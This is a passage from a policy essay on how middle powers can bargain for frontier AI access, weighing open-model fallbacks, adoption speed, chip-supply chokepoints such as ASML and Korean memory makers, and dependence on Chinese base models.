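A model that is falling behind can still process tax returns, so the second answer is too harsh. But a sovereign fallback costs far more than hosting an open model and would probably be weaker. An army or an intelligence service might still pay for one, to be surer that nobody has tampered with the weights. For most other users, a well-tested foreign open model is good enough.

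### Does adoption matter more than access?

Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Unlike the poorest countries, they have functioning industries and bureaucracies to transform, and they don't have to spend their resources on the race to build the models, as the United States and China do.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also stress adoption, arguing that changes in people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They are more sceptical in that they don't assume the automation of AI research will end in superintelligence, but they take it seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

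If they are right, a middle power has less reason to fear a lag of a few months. Suppose frontier access could be worth 1,000, but its institutions change so slowly that the country gets only 120 from it. With a fallback worth 80, the bargaining price is 20 instead of 460. The country has less need for the best model because it couldn't make full use of it. The price will rise as its institutions improve, but the country gains time.

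Leicht's main objection concerns competition. He expects AI to make competitive margins in other industries as thin as those in high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to gain microseconds. Governments may face a flood of AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings that they can't process without comparable tools. Attackers can also start using a new model without the institutional reforms a government may need first.

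The view that adoption sets the pace also fits AI research poorly. The leading companies build the tools, employ the people who use them and can change how they work within days, so they face few of the usual delays in adoption. Frontier AI could therefore advance quickly for some time while the wider economy changes slowly. In that case, an open model would serve a middle power's hospitals and factories quite well while its AI researchers fell further behind.

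Davidson gives a reason to think middle powers could gain from adoption even then. AI needs factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and trusted brands to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain should go to whoever owns these assets. In the interview with Reed, Leicht similarly asks what stays scarce if intelligence becomes abundant. But according to the interview summary, the United States would still have more leverage, and an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut the middle powers out.

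### Which chokepoints could a country really use?

A chokepoint gives a country bargaining power by making the seller worse off if talks fail, whereas a fallback makes the country itself better off. Suppose again that the frontier is worth 1,000 and the fallback 80. If the country could impose an embargo that cost the American side 500 and itself 50, the bargaining price would fall from 460 to 235.

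A chipmaking chokepoint, unlike an ageing fallback, becomes more powerful as frontier AI becomes more valuable, because going without new chips then means losing more. This helps explain why Winter-Levy finds chokepoints useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the dangerous ones.

*Dutch lithography.* ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. guywj calls it the most rigorous test of Europe's leverage. But so far the United States has used this chokepoint more than the Netherlands has. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019. In *The Long Peace That Isn’t*, guywj uses ASML as an example of how middle powers with little leverage suffer when the United States and China use economic measures against each other.

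A Dutch embargo on the United States would be hard to carry out. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in California, and Washington could block their export. Most of the chips for American AI companies come from TSMC, so an effective embargo would have to cover Taiwan, a middle power that the Netherlands would want as an ally. An embargo would also take effect slowly, whereas Washington ended access to Fable 5 within hours. Factories would keep using the machines they had, although they would feel the loss of ASML's maintenance sooner than the lack of new machines.

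Every new AI chip needs large amounts of very fast memory, and two of the three main suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Stopping deliveries would therefore have an effect within months, much sooner than withholding new lithography machines would. Huawei's dependence on foreign memory suggests how much power this gives South Korea.

But the third supplier, Micron, is American and could give American customers priority. South Korea also relies on American troops for its defence and on Nvidia chips, which contain the memory it would withhold. It is probably in a better position to negotiate quietly over deliveries and prices than to make an open threat.

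Few other countries have anything comparable, and they can't acquire it quickly. Winter-Levy cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors, which began in the early 1980s, as a bet that paid off. Chatham House considers it an open question which companies will be the ASMLs and TSMCs of the 2030s, and notes that Taiwan's importance to the chip industry has not freed it from the danger of conflict with China. Automated research could also weaken existing chokepoints by helping the leaders design around them, though an EUV machine has taken decades of engineering that no model can replace by reasoning alone.

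Countries could also pool their chokepoints, as guywj proposes. *Why Europe Risks Losing its Strategic Moment*, from Bocconi's Institute for European Policymaking, cites a study which found that the EU and Japan could gain significant bargaining power over China by combining their strengths. But both would find it much harder to threaten the United States, which protects them.

Dubach distinguishes the chance that the United States cuts Europe off from the damage if that happens. ASML may lower the chance, but it does nothing to reduce the damage. An open model would reduce the damage but does little to prevent the cutoff. A country with both is in a stronger position than a country with only one, because its threat of an embargo is more credible if its hospitals and ministries could keep working through the retaliation.

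### How dependent are other countries on Chinese base models?

The Tony Blair Institute reported in February 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 50 to 60% of new open-model adoption in recent months, against 25 to 30% for American ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, ORF Middle East found that Chinese models handled more than 45% of weekly traffic in April, up from less than 2% in October 2024. OpenRouter traffic overstates the Chinese share of all AI use because, for example, most of OpenAI's customers go to the company directly.

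Government projects have depended less on China, since most of those with a named base model were built on Meta's Llama. But Meta has turned away from open releases, so a government that wants to update a Llama-based model now has to choose between a Chinese base and a weaker American one.

A country that builds on an open model is less dependent on it than it may seem, because it has the weights and can move to a different base model with little computing power. Most of the work is testing the new model and fixing what breaks. A government can adapt another model the same way if it keeps its own training examples and tests, but it may have to start again if it hired a contractor and kept only the finished product.

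Dependence is much harder to escape when chips, cloud services and software come with the model. The Tony Blair Institute calls this vertical lock-in, and cites Huawei's marketing of DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in the region. It uses the term horizontal lock-in for cases where a country's firms build so many applications around one family of models that switching becomes too expensive. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht fears that unprepared governments will suddenly need AI infrastructure and accept a ready-made Chinese system on Beijing's terms.

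Hosting a Chinese model in the West doesn't fully remove the connection to China. In April, Alibaba announced a partnership with the American company Fireworks AI to run Qwen 3.6 Plus on Western infrastructure. Customers can then keep their data out of China, but the next version still has to come from Alibaba. According to ORF Middle East, Beijing has also signalled that models developed in China remain within its reach even if the company reorganises itself in Singapore.

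Chinese open models can strengthen a country's bargaining position with the United States even if it refuses to use them. The Tony Blair Institute argues that both superpowers see open models as a way to draw middle powers towards their own technology. If Washington wants its allies to buy American AI, it has to offer terms that compare well with a strong, free model. A government would weaken its position in negotiations by excluding Chinese models by law, and it can test them and keep one available without committing itself to anything.

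Research automation creates a less visible form of dependence. When a Chinese model writes the training data, designs the tests and checks the results for a national model, its errors and political biases can pass into the national model even though none of its weights do. A team can catch some of these by having another developer's model repeat a sample of the work, but models trained on much the same internet text will share some mistakes. Specialists therefore still have to write some of the tests, and the countries with the fewest specialists are the most tempted to automate that work.
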